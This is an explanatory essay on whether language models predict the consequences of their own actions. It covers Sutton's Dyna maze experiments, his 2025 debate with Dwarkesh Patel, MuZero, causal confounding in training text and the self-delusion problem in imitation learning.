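# Do language models predict the consequences of their own actions, or only represent the state of the world?

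## Sutton's world model and the Dyna architecture

In artificial intelligence, a world model is the part of a system that represents its surroundings, but researchers use the phrase in two senses. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for what it does, a world model is a learned model that predicts the situation that would follow from a given situation and action. In interpretability research, which examines the inner workings of trained neural networks, the phrase often means a description of the current situation that a researcher can read from a network's internal activity. Much of the argument over whether large language models (the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) have world models conflates these senses, although a network could have the second kind without the first.

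Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, uses "world model" in the predictive sense. Around 1990, at GTE Laboratories, he built a family of learning programs called Dyna. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning and Reacting* (Sutton, 1991) describes the learned component as "a model of the effects of the agent's actions on the world". He kept that meaning in the four-part agent he proposed in 2022 and in his 2025 criticism of language models.

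### A maze and its vocabulary

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), Sutton tested his program in a maze of 6 rows and 9 columns. One cell is the start, another is the goal, and a few are barriers. From every open cell the program can move up, down, left or right. A move into a barrier or the outer wall leaves it where it was. Moving into the goal earns a reward of 1 and returns the program to the start. Every other move earns 0.

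The maze later became a textbook example. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a draft textbook chapter, gives it 47 states, so the other seven of its 54 cells are barriers. In *dynaQ maze Script* (Weatherwax, 2007), the start is in the third row of the first column and the goal is in the top right corner. The shortest route between them takes 14 moves, compared with ten if there were no barriers.

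The *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, and ideally it holds everything about the past that affects what comes next. In this example the state is the cell the program is in, because what can happen next doesn't depend on how the program got there. An *action* is an output of the agent (the program that acts) that can change what happens next, here one of the four moves. *Reward* is the number the agent receives from the world after each action. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in a state. It may involve chance, in which case π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s.

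The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward, with later rewards counting for less. Each extra step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate, γ, which is 0.95 in the textbook. For an agent that always takes the shortest route, the cell next to the goal is therefore worth 1, and the starting cell, 13 moves further back, is worth 0.95¹³, or about 0.51.

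### What the model has to predict

A *transition model* takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward. When outcomes are random, it returns a probability distribution, usually written P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A fuller version, P(s′, r | s, a), also covers the reward r. In Sutton's maze every move has a single outcome, so moving up from the cell below the goal leads to the goal with probability 1. If the floor were slippery, moving up might lead to the cell above with probability 0.8 and to the cells on either side with probability 0.1 each.

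A distribution model lists every possible outcome with its probability, while a sample model produces one outcome at random according to those probabilities. Dyna only samples its model. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* illustrates the difference with the sum of a dozen dice. Writing a program that rolls the dice and adds them up is easy, but working out the probability of every total takes more effort.

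The model must take the action as an input, so that one can hold the state fixed, substitute an action the agent did not take, and predict what would have happened. Such a prediction is *action-conditioned*. *Planning* depends on it, because planning means using a transition model to evaluate actions without taking them. Many planners use *rollouts*, which are several predicted steps in a row, each starting from the previous prediction. Dyna instead looks one step ahead, adjusts the value of the starting state to fit the value of the state it reached, and repeats this from different states. Sutton called this relaxation planning, and pointed out that these shallow searches end up with the same result as a conventional search of any depth.

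### The Dyna loop

Each pass through the loop mixes real experience with hypothetical experience:

1. *Act.* The agent looks at its current state, and its policy picks an action.
2. *Observe.* The world returns the next state and a reward.
3. *Update the model.* The agent stores what happened. In the simplest version the model is a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and the agent writes the latest result into the entry.
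4. *Learn from the real step.* The agent adjusts its values, and through them its policy, in the light of the reward and the state it reached.
5. *Learn from hypothetical steps.* The agent picks a state and an action, takes the next state and reward from the model instead of the world, and applies the same learning rule as in step 4. It does this k times and then goes back to step 1.

Steps 4 and 5 use the same rule, so planning needs no extra machinery once the agent has a model. Hypothetical steps change the values and the policy, but only real steps change the model. To correct a wrong prediction, the agent has to take the action in the world and record the different result. This report calls that *outcome correction*. A predictor can be action-conditioned without outcome correction, as with a table written by hand and never revised, but Dyna's model has both properties.

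### One update by hand

Sutton built Dyna in two versions. Dyna-AHC, which Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, called Dyna-PI, keeps one table of state values and a separate policy. Dyna-Q borrows Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins published in 1989, and keeps a single table Q(s, a) with the estimated value of taking action a in state s. The policy then needs no table of its own, since the agent can pick the action with the highest entry. After each step, real or hypothetical, the rule is

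Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over all actions b available in the next state s′. The first two terms in the bracket, r + γ max Q(s′, b), are a fresh estimate of what the action is worth. The whole bracket is the gap between that estimate and the old one, and β sets how much of the gap to close at once.

Suppose β = 0.1, γ = 0.95, and every entry starts at zero. The agent wanders until it moves up into the goal from cell A, just below it. The reward is 1, and there is no future value to add because the trip has ended. The entry for (A, up) therefore rises to 0 + 0.1 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.1. Every other entry is still zero, because each earlier move brought no reward and led to a cell whose entries were all zero.

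The agent is now back at the start and begins to draw on its model. Suppose it draws cell B, directly below A, with the action up. The table lists A as the next state and 0 as the reward, so the value of (B, up) becomes 0 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.95 × 0.1 − 0) = 0.0095. If the agent draws (A, up) next, the value of (A, up) rises to 0.19, and another draw of (B, up) raises the value of (B, up) to 0.0266. With enough draws, (A, up) settles at 1, (B, up) at 0.95, and the move into B from the cell before it at 0.9025. These updates spread value backwards from the goal while the agent stays at the start. Without the model, (B, up) would stay at zero until the agent walked through B again.

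Most early draws change nothing because they land on moves from one zero-valued cell to another, and the rule leaves the value at zero. Later researchers improved on Dyna by starting the draws from cells whose values had just changed and working backwards.

### What happened in the maze

In the main experiment, Sutton ran Dyna-AHC with 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps per real step and averaged 100 runs of each. With 0 hypothetical steps, the program is an ordinary trial-and-error learner. Its trips got much shorter with practice, but those of the other two versions shortened far faster, and the version with 100 hypothetical steps was generally following the optimal path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, the trial-and-error learner had learned only the last move before the goal, while the version with 100 hypothetical steps had a policy covering a good part of the maze and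 was extending it back toward the start.

The textbook version of the experiment, which used Dyna-Q and 30 repetitions, had the same result. According to *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a program without planning took about 25 trips to get close to the best possible performance, one with five hypothetical steps per real step took about five, and one with 50 took three. The first trip took about 1,700 moves in every case, because hypothetical steps have no reward to spread until the program happens to reach the goal.

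These numbers include only moves in the world, not computation. A program with 100 hypothetical steps does 101 updates for every move, so the method is useful where real moves are slow, expensive or dangerous and computation is fast. The maze also favors the method because it never changes and no move has a random outcome, so whatever the program records in its table after a real move is exactly right and stays right.

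Sutton's other two experiments undercut that reassurance. He ran three programs, each with 10 hypothetical steps per real step: Dyna-AHC, plain Dyna-Q, and a Dyna-Q with an exploration bonus, called Dyna-Q+. For each combination of state and action, Dyna-Q+ counts the number n of time steps since it last tried that action in the real environment. In its updates it adds ε√n to the reward, where ε is a small constant, so an action becomes more attractive the longer it goes untried. If ε were 0.001, an action untried for 2,500 steps would get a bonus of 0.05.

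In the blocking experiment, Sutton let the programs learn a short path for 1,000 steps, then closed it and opened a longer one elsewhere. All three models were now wrong, since each still held a route through what had become a wall. Over 50 runs, both Dyna-Q programs reliably found the new path after about 800 steps. Dyna-AHC earned almost nothing for the remaining 2,000. (The textbook chapter, which shows a similar trio of programs, has all three recover in the end, so the failure of Dyna-AHC may owe something to the details of the set-up.)

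In the shortcut experiment, Sutton gave the programs 3,000 steps to learn a long path, then opened a shorter one and left the long path as it was. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. The other two kept taking the long path, and more planning would have made them less likely to find the new one. Their tables did not include the opening, so every hypothetical step reinforced the old route. During the first 3,000 steps, Dyna-Q+ earned reward at a slightly lower rate because it kept retesting old actions when there was nothing new to find.

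When a learned model makes the world look better than it is, the agent tends to correct the error, because its plan takes it to the place where the prediction fails. But an error that makes the world look worse can last indefinitely, because the plan keeps the agent away from the evidence. An agent that learns a model in Sutton's sense therefore gets no correction about an action it never tries, however much other data it collects.

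### Knowing the cell and knowing the move

Before its first move, Sutton's program can identify which cell it is in, because every open cell gives it a different input. But it has no information about what its four moves do. "Up" is only a label on one of its outputs, and its input doesn't show whether there is a barrier above the current cell. For the cell below the goal, its model has either no entry or a placeholder for the result of moving up. Sutton's Dyna-Q programs initially predicted that an untried move would leave the agent where it was, which is false wherever the way is open.

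So the maze program starts with a perfect *state encoding*, meaning information about the current state, but no useful transition model. It learns the transition model later, one real move at a time.

Watching someone else walk the maze would not necessarily supply it. Imagine a program that has seen ten thousand trips by a walker who always takes the same 14-move route. It could learn to name the next cell from the current one without a single error. What it would have learned is P(s′ | s), with no action in it, and this relates to the transition model as follows:

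P(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

The sum runs over the actions a, and π is the walker's policy. The watcher's prediction is therefore an average over actions, weighted by how often the walker chooses each one. If the walker always goes right in some cell, the average contains no information about going up from there. If the walker changes habits, the predictions start to fail even though the maze hasn't changed. A walker with more varied moves would leave a more useful record. If the record also listed each move beside the cell it led to, the watcher could learn P(s′ | s, a) for every move the walker had tried, without ever entering the maze.

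Skill at a task is also poor evidence that a system predicts the consequences of its actions. Sutton's trial-and-error learner gets much better at the maze, yet it has nothing that predicts the next cell. A finished Q table comes closer, because its entries depend on the action as well as the state, but each entry is a single number for expected reward. The table can rank moving up above moving left, but it can't give the cell that moving up would lead to. Reinforcement-learning researchers call programs of this kind model-free.

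In some respects Sutton's standard is easy to meet. Dyna's model is a lookup table that returns whatever happened last time. It does not generalize from one cell to the next, and nobody would say it understands the maze. It qualifies because it takes an action as input, returns a next state, and is updated when the actual result differs. The program also has the large advantage of being given the state directly, which Sutton listed among the limits of his results. Outside a toy maze, a system usually has to infer the state from partial evidence, and doing that well is a substantial achievement even if the system learns nothing about the effects of actions.

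A pretrained language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Engineers train it on a very large body of existing writing. At each position, the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39. The program then shifts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The whole objective is to minimize the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the loss on each token given the tokens before it. "Pretrained" refers to this stage alone, before developers train the network to follow instructions or reward it for completing tasks. During pretraining, the network's predictions never become part of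 the text, because the next token is always the one the author wrote. Its output starts to change its input only when someone uses it to write, by drawing a token from its probabilities, adding that token to the text and running the network again.

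## What Sutton denies about language models

The difference between predicting a finished text and writing a new one underlies an argument Sutton had with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel made the usual case that a network would have to build a model of the world to imitate trillions of tokens of internet text, and that current networks seem to have very good ones. Sutton disagreed with most of this, answering that mimicking what people say is "not really to build a model of the world at all". He argued that language models mimic people, who do have a model of the world, and that these models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

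### The argument in the interview

The conversation wanders, but Sutton's reasoning has four steps:

1. A world model predicts what will happen if you do something.
2. A language model learns from examples of situations and what a person did in them.
3. The token it predicts is therefore the next thing to say, which makes it the model's action. The world's response to that action is a separate thing, and the model has no prediction of it.
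4. A prediction worth the name can turn out wrong, and a learner changes when it does. A language model makes no adjustment when something unexpected happens.

In the maze notation, steps 1 to 3 amount to the claim that the network has learned π(a | s), the policy of the people who wrote its training text, rather than a world model, P(s′ | s, a). Step 4 is a separate objection about what happens to the network after it makes a prediction, whatever the prediction is about.

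Patel first objected to the idea that a model has no expectation of how its listener will respond. He pointed out that a model can answer when asked what a user might say next. Sutton agreed that it would answer well, but said this wasn't a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model would not be surprised, and would not change, if the user said something else.

With that answer, Sutton relies on step 4 instead of step 3, but step 4 alone doesn't establish the conclusion. If a model makes good forecasts of the different replies that a blunt email and a polite one would get, it has predicted the consequences of two alternative actions, whether or not its parameters change afterward. A handwritten transition table that is never revised can also predict consequences. The lack of adjustment is a good reason to expect a model's mistakes to persist, but it doesn't show that the model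 makes no predictions.

Patel then brought up what models do within a single conversation, such as writing that their approach to a math problem is wrong and starting over. Sutton repeated that nothing changes based on what happens. His reason became clear later in the interview, when he said that a continual learner would put new information into its weights (the network's parameters) instead of into the context window, the text that the network reads when it produces a token. He was blunter in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published with him and Javed, his co-founder at the start-up Oak Lab. When the interviewers mentioned memory features and learning in context, he answered, "Their weights never change."

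Patel's last objection was that next-token prediction is literally a prediction of what comes next, followed by an update on the surprise. Sutton disagreed, saying that the next token is what the model should say and is therefore an action. But less than a minute later, while arguing that predicting tokens is not a goal, he said, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them."

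Those two remarks conflict, since an action can influence what comes next, but each is true of a different phase. During pretraining, the network's predictions are not actions, and Patel is right that the training loss corrects them. When someone later uses the network to write, its tokens become actions, and Sutton is right that the correction has stopped.

Sutton made an exception for mathematics. He said that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is computational and close to standard planning, and that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he denies that a language model learns the consequences of actions in the empirical world, where nobody can write down the rules beforehand.

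### Is the token an action?

Step 3 gets unexpected support from *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), an opinion paper that tries to prove that language models are world models of a restricted kind. Dubois defines the state as the whole sequence of tokens so far and the action as the next token, so the transition model only appends the token to the sequence. This transition model is always correct, and it is the same for every language model, including an untrained one that produces gibberish. Dubois acknowledges that everything the network learned in training is in its policy. By this definition every language model has a transition model, but it is a trivial one, and Sutton would have no reason to dispute it.

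Step 3 is wrong to treat all the text a network trains on as a record of what someone chose to do. A lot of text records what happened in response to an action. In a transcript of a conversation, the second speaker's words are a response to the first speaker's. A computer terminal log has a command on one line and the machine's output on the next. Cookbooks and accident reports describe what somebody did and then the result. A network that predicts such passages well is predicting what followed an action that appears in its input, like the watcher from the maze who has a list of the moves as well as the cells. The training text therefore includes some evidence about consequences, though they are consequences of what other people and machines did.

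A blog post, *Sutton's View* (2025), considers the same problem using the example of a boiling pot. A language model will tell you, if asked, that touching the pot will burn you. The post sets out a transition model and then asks whether describing a consequence in words is as good as having such a model. It treats text as a second-hand record of human exploration, in which people did things, saw what happened and wrote some of it down. The record is incomplete because people have tried only a fraction of what they could, and writing loses part of what they saw, heard and felt.

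The model's answer about the pot passes Sutton's test in form, because it depends on the action in the question, and replacing "touch" with "put a lid on" changes it. Experiments would have to show whether the answers stay correct for actions nobody has written about. But the person asking, not the model, would touch the pot. The model's only action here is its answer, and the pot question doesn't test whether the model can predict what that answer will lead the person to do.

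Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and another critic of language models, defines a world model as Sutton does, by its ability to predict consequences. He told Brown University (2026) that a world model takes the current state of the world and "an action that you imagine taking" and predicts the resulting state. He added that you can use such a model for planning.

### Patel's second thoughts

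In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel restated Sutton's position more clearly than Sutton had. In his summary, a true world model predicts how the environment changes in response to different actions, whereas language models learn what a human would say next. Patel conceded that developers do not specifically train language models to model how their actions will affect the world.

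He still thought the dispute over the phrase was semantic. He cared whether a model of human writing helps a system start learning from real outcomes, and he thought it plainly does. Models have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning, and nobody could have trained them to do it without first training them on human writing. He also complained that people who deny that these models' representations count as a world model are defining the term by how they think one must be built, rather than by the abilities it implies.

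That complaint is fair for step 4, which requires the system to learn in a particular way, from its own failed predictions. It doesn't apply to step 1, because predicting what different actions would lead to is an ability, and we can test for it without knowing how the system acquired it.

Patel also objected that Sutton's picture is out of date because current models go through a lot of reinforcement learning after pretraining. They do, which weakens the charge that they only imitate. But reinforcement learning can improve a policy without producing a transition model, as it did for Sutton's trial-and-error learner in the maze. Patel estimated that a model learns about one bit from a reward at the end of an episode, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long. He suggested that training the network on all the tokens it observes, including those that came back after it acted, would produce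 something like Sutton's transition model. He had heard from researchers that the simplest way to do this doesn't work well.

### The four-part agent

In the interview, Sutton said he was uncomfortable with people calling everything a "model", and named four parts that an agent needs. He had described these parts three years earlier in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022), which argues that psychology, economics, control theory, neuroscience and artificial intelligence already describe agents this way in different terms.

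*Perception* turns observations and past actions into what Sutton calls the subjective state, a summary of the agent's interaction with the world so far. In a program that plays Atari games, this state may be the last four video frames and the latest action. In deep learning, it is usually the moment-to-moment activity of a recurrent neural network, which takes its own earlier activity as input. Perception also includes interpretation, such as a chess player seeing threats and pawn structure on a board.

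The *reactive policy* quickly produces an action from the subjective state. The *value function* and the *transition model* do the same jobs as in the maze, but from the subjective state. In planning, the agent simulates actions with the transition model, judges the results with the value function, and adjusts the policy to favor the actions that turn out well. Sutton's example of a transition model in the interview was his idea of how Patel had traveled from California to Edmonton, which is much larger in scale than a muscle movement.

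A pretrained language model fits part of Sutton's scheme easily. The activations it computes from its context serve as the subjective state, so any state encoding belongs to perception. Its next-token probabilities are the policy. Pretraining has no reward, so the training objective doesn't require a value function. The dispute is over the fourth part, the transition model, which would predict the consequences of the model's actions.

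### Did he deny state encoding?

Defenders of Sutton's view can make a decent case that experiments finding a board position or a map inside a network don't contradict him. If state encoding belongs to perception and the dispute is about the transition model, he never denied that networks could contain such things. He listed perception and the transition model as separate parts, and the reason he gave in the interview concerned consequences, since a world model would let you predict what would happen. He never mentioned network activations, and Patel never asked about them. Sequoia Capital's interview also supports this reading. Khurram Javed, the co-founder, said there that you can change a language model's state by giving it more context, and that the model has learned to use the new state in its next prediction. He objected that the weights stay the same.

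Sutton told Patel that mimicry does not build a model of the world "at all", which is a stronger claim than his reasons support. In his 2022 paper, he wrote that one could call the transition model a "world model", but that this would overstate its role, because "much of what constitutes a model of the world" is in perception and its representations of state. By that account, a language model that encodes state well has a large part of a world model. To say it has none at all, Sutton would have to deny that it has the perception too, and nothing he said to Patel supports that.

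Sutton's argument is compatible with language models encoding the state of the world, but he did deny that they do in one sweeping sentence. His argument is the better guide to what evidence would count against him. The sweeping sentence explains why so many people thought that finding a board position inside a network would be enough to refute him.

### Where perception and prediction overlap

Assigning state to perception and consequences to the transition model works for the maze program, which receives its cell as an input. It works less well once an agent has to infer its situation. Suppose the agent can't see which cell it is in and keeps a probability b(s) for each cell. After it takes action a and gets observation o, the standard update is

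b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where the sum runs over the cells s it might have been in, and the symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The transition model sits in the middle of the formula. On the slippery floor, an agent that was sure of its cell and moved up would give 0.8 to the cell above and 0.1 to each of the cells beside it. If it then senses no barrier, and the cell on the right is the only one of the three with a barrier, its probabilities become 0.89 for the cell above and 0.11 for the one on the left. This is perception, in the sense that it gives the agent's present situation, but the agent couldn't have done it without predicting the effect of its own move.

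Predictive state representations go further and remove the hidden cells. Michael Littman, Satinder Singh and Sutton proposed them in *Predictive Representations of State* (2002). These representations are built from tests, each of which pairs a sequence of actions with a sequence of observations. The prediction for a test is the probability of getting those observations if you took those actions. The state is a list of such predictions, chosen so that you can calculate the prediction for any other test from them. For a world with n hidden states, the list never needs more than n entries.

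Suppose a drawer is either locked or unlocked and slides shut after you pull it. When you pull it, it either opens or sticks. Turning the key locks it if it was unlocked and unlocks it otherwise. You only need to track one number, p, the probability that the drawer would open if you pulled it. If p is 0.7 and you turn the key, p becomes 0.3. If you then pull and the drawer sticks, p becomes 0, and turning the key again makes it 1. A researcher who found p inside a network might report that the network encodes the drawer's state, locked or unlocked. But p is also a prediction of what pulling the drawer would do, and for this system there is no fact about which of the two it really is.

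MuZero, a program that Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games. It has three networks, which correspond closely to Sutton's parts of an agent. The first turns recent screens or board positions into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, which Sutton treats as separate parts. To choose a move, MuZero searches through many possible sequences of actions, using the second network in place of the rules of the game.

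In training, MuZero starts from a position in a recorded game and runs the second network forward along the moves that the player made. The training program compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with targets from the game and the search, and adjusts all three networks together. It never compares a hidden state with a board, so the hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't help to predict those quantities and need not resemble a recognizable position. A researcher could therefore look for the board in MuZero's hidden state and find a poor copy, even though the program predicts the results of its moves well enough to win. Sutton's framework allows for this, since he says that the subjective state may not correspond to how the world works.

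Sutton's 2022 paper cites MuZero as evidence that learning a model and planning with it was beginning to work in large applications. In 2026 Sutton told Sequoia Capital that nobody in the field has learned a model and then planned with it, though he allowed that there was probably some odd counterexample. MuZero is a counterexample, and not an odd one. Javed's narrower claim, that nobody has done this with abstractions the system discovered for itself, is easier to defend. MuZero's model advances one move at a time, whereas a person planning a trip to Edmonton thinks in steps much larger than single footsteps.

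### Five conditions

Because these things come apart, it helps to ask about them separately:

1. *State encoding.* The system holds information about the current situation that goes beyond a copy of its input.
2. *Action-conditioned prediction.* Given a state and an action, it predicts what follows, and its prediction changes appropriately when the action changes.
3. *Application to its own actions.* It can do this for actions that it might itself take, including the text it might write.
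4. *Outcome correction.* When a prediction fails, the system changes so that it predicts better next time.
5. *Use in planning.* It uses the predictions to choose among actions before taking any of them.

The second and third conditions make up Sutton's definition, and both are in his 1991 description of Dyna's model. A system that meets the second condition without the third simulates the effects of other agents' actions. It might do this very well, and one could build a planner around it, but Sutton's complaint that a language model doesn't predict the reply to what it says would still apply.

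A transition model has to start from some state, so it must encode one. As MuZero shows, the definition doesn't require that researchers be able to read that state.

The last two conditions describe how Dyna learns its model and what Dyna does with the model. Sutton treats them as separate from the model when he isn't arguing about language models. In the abstract of his August 2025 talk, Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), he asks for agents that learn continually and, in a separate sentence, for world models and planning. Javed also uses the word "model" for a simulator hand-written by engineers, and his complaint is that it improves only when the engineers notice a mistake.

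Whether outcomes correct a language model's predictions depends on whether we count changes to its context or only changes to its weights. New text in the context window can alter the model's next prediction, but only while the text stays there. Changes to the weights last, but the weights don't change in ordinary use. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the code editor Cursor is a partial exception, because its developers collect data from many users of its autocomplete model and update the weights in batches.

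## What theory says about text training and about competent agents

Mathematics can settle part of this dispute without looking inside a network. The first question is what a network would learn about the effects of actions if it minimized its next-token loss. The second is whether an agent that is good at reaching many different goals must have a transition model, however it was trained.

### Action tokens and outcome tokens

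In a terminal log, a person types a command and the machine prints a result. Call the text before the command h, the tokens of the command a, and the tokens of the result o. The probability that a network gives the whole log is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, so the loss is a sum of three parts:

−log p(h) − log p(a | h) − log p(o | h, a)

The second part falls when the network gets better at predicting what people type, so it trains a policy. The third part falls when the network gets better at predicting what the machine prints after a given command. Because the command is part of the input, it trains an action-conditioned predictor. Nobody has to mark which tokens are actions and which are outcomes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) makes the same argument for any record in which actions and observations alternate.

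The training loss is also lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, separately for each command. Suppose a certain command fails in 30% of the logs where it follows a certain history. If the network gives failure a probability p, its average loss there is −0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p). This is 0.76 at p = 0.1 and 0.69 at p = 0.5, and its lowest value is 0.61, at p = 0.3.

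All this requires the text to record the action. If it doesn't, the network can only average over the possible actions, weighted by how often people take them, like the watcher in the maze who saw the cells but not the moves. Suppose that bakers who post about a recipe open the oven early 20% of the time, and that the cake sinks 60% of the time when they do and 10% of the time when they don't. If the posts report only how the cake turned out, the best possible estimate of the chance that it sinks is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 20%.

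What a network learns also depends on the order of the words. A newspaper might report that a warehouse burned down after a guard left a heater on, which puts the outcome before the action. Zhu shows that a network trained on text in this order learns p(o | h), which is an average like the baker's 20%, and then p(a | h, o), which is a guess at the cause given the result. A network trained only on such reports could be good at explaining fires but poor at predicting what a heater will do. Ordinary text has both orders, so it trains both abilities to some extent.

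If no training log contains a certain command after a certain history, the model's prediction of the result doesn't affect the loss. A network may still generalize correctly to that command, but a low loss doesn't guarantee it. Zhu accepts this limit, writing that standard pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

### Why appending a token predicts nothing

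The split into actions and outcomes works because someone other than the person typing produces the outcome tokens. Dubois drops that split and treats every next token as an action, so his transition model is trivial. After "The kettle is", the action "hot" leads to "The kettle is hot" with probability 1, whether or not a hot kettle exists.

Whether a model predicts the consequences of its actions becomes a meaningful question again if we treat a whole message as the action and the conversation after the other person's reply as the next state. The transition is then P(reply | conversation, message), which depends on a person, so the model's estimate of it can be wrong. The same network is a policy when it assigns probabilities to the tokens of its own message and a transition model when it assigns probabilities to the tokens of the reply.

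### Watching an action and choosing it

A network can predict the outcomes in its training text perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if it acted, because of what writers leave out. Hu and Shu (2023), in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models*, point out that text carries a good deal of causal knowledge, for instance that water pours out when you push a bottle over. But text often omits the writers' situation, intentions and beliefs, which explain why people acted as they did.

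Suppose that half of the patients with some disease have a mild case and half have a severe one. With a drug, 90% of mild cases recover, and without it 80% do. For severe cases the figures are 50% and 40%. Doctors can see how sick a patient is, and they give the drug to 90% of the mild cases and 10% of the severe ones. Their notes record the treatment and the result but not the severity. Out of 200 patients, the numbers are:

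| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 treated patients | 90 | 10 | 81 + 5 = 86 |
| 100 untreated patients | 10 | 90 | 8 + 36 = 44 |

In the notes, 86% of patients recover with the drug and 44% without it. But if everyone got the drug, 70% would recover (half of 90% plus half of 50%), and if no one did, 60% would. The drug adds only 10 percentage points. The difference in the notes is 42 points because the doctors mostly gave the drug to people who were likely to get better anyway.

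A network that learned these notes perfectly would predict recovery with probability 0.86 after the words "gave the drug". That is the correct answer for the next patient whom these doctors decide to treat. It is the wrong answer for a patient whom the network itself decides to treat without knowing the severity. The two quantities are

P(recovery | drug) = Σ P(recovery | drug, severity) P(severity | drug)

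P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, severity) P(severity)

where each sum runs over mild and severe. The notation do(drug), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for setting the action from outside instead of observing that somebody chose it. The formulas differ only in the last factor. Among patients whom the doctors treated, 90% are mild, whereas among all patients 50% are. Next-token training targets the first quantity, and a planner needs the second.

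The planner would still make the right choice here, since the drug does help, but the same error can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the drug instead lowers everyone's chances by 10 points, so that mild cases recover 80% of the time with it and 90% without, and severe cases 40% and 50%. If the doctors treat the same patients as before, 76% of the treated recover and 54% of the untreated. A planner that relied on the notes would give everyone the drug, and 60% would recover, compared with 70% without it.

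More notes of the same kind wouldn't help, since the proportions would stay the same. Notes that included the severity would help, because the network could then predict separately for mild and severe cases, and within each group it makes no difference who chose the treatment. Reports of clinical trials also help, because if a text states that a coin toss decided who got the drug, the recovery rate that follows is the 70% the planner needs. Text training can therefore teach the effects of chosen actions where writers recorded either their reasons or an experiment, but many ordinary records contain neither.

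### Self-delusion

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyzed what happens when a model trained to predict an expert's actions starts choosing actions itself. The model treats its own action as evidence about the world, an error they call self-delusion.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and the other with a frog. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model that sees only which box the expert opened and what was in it will correctly learn that the expert picks each box half the time and always finds the prize. If the model then chooses a box itself, it picks at random and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, when the correct probability is one half. The prediction fails because the expert knew where the prize was and the model doesn't.

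Better prediction could not fix this. In a different game, the host might put the prize in whichever box the player opens. The records would look identical, with every opened box followed by a prize, but here the model would be right to expect the prize after its own choice. Telling the two games apart requires knowing whether somebody placed the prize before or after the choice, and the records don't contain that.

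The error can also get worse as evidence against it builds up. Ortega and colleagues modeled a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model that uses these probabilities plays by itself, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as though the expert had made it, the pull counts six to one in favor of arm 3 being the best. The missing payout counts only three to one against, so the odds in favor of arm 3 double. The probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33% after one losing pull and to 89% after five. If the model counts only the payout, which is the correct procedure, the probability falls to 8% after the first losing pull.

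They ran each procedure three times for twenty rounds. With the faulty one, two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm, and one of those pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds and won five times. With the correct procedure, all three runs were pulling the best arm almost every time by the end. Three short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic behind them is general. People may have a guard against a similar confusion. Ortega and colleagues cite a hypothesis that the brain's motor system sends the senses a copy of each command, so that people don't mistake the effects of their own movements for something in the environment. According to the hypothesis, this is why you can't tickle yourself.

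For a language model, the hidden factor is whatever the writer of a text knew or intended, and the model's own tokens are its actions. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that tells a customer the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that it is tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks. In their account, the chatbot treats its earlier sentence as if someone who had seen the menu had written it. They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the context reveals a lot about the hidden factor, as it would if the customer had pasted in the menu. It could be large when the context has little information or is ambiguous and the model can't gather more evidence.

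Ortega and colleagues also proposed a remedy for training. The model predicts what the expert would do and then draws its own action, which goes into its memory. The expert then says what they would have done, and the training program computes the loss on that answer. This requires an expert who can respond to situations the model created. The method generally fails with a fixed set of recorded demonstrations, because once the model departs from a recording, the recording no longer shows what would have come next. They regarded learning from fixed recordings as an open problem.

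Predicting outcomes is easier to correct than predicting the expert's actions. If the model acts and the training program then computes the loss on what the environment sends back, the model learns P(o | do(a)) for its own actions, as long as its choices depend only on what it can see. A system that had treated patients itself would learn 70%, not 86%. Patel suggested training on the tokens that come back after a model acts, because they carry more information than a single reward. A better argument for his suggestion is that these tokens teach the model the effects of its own actions.

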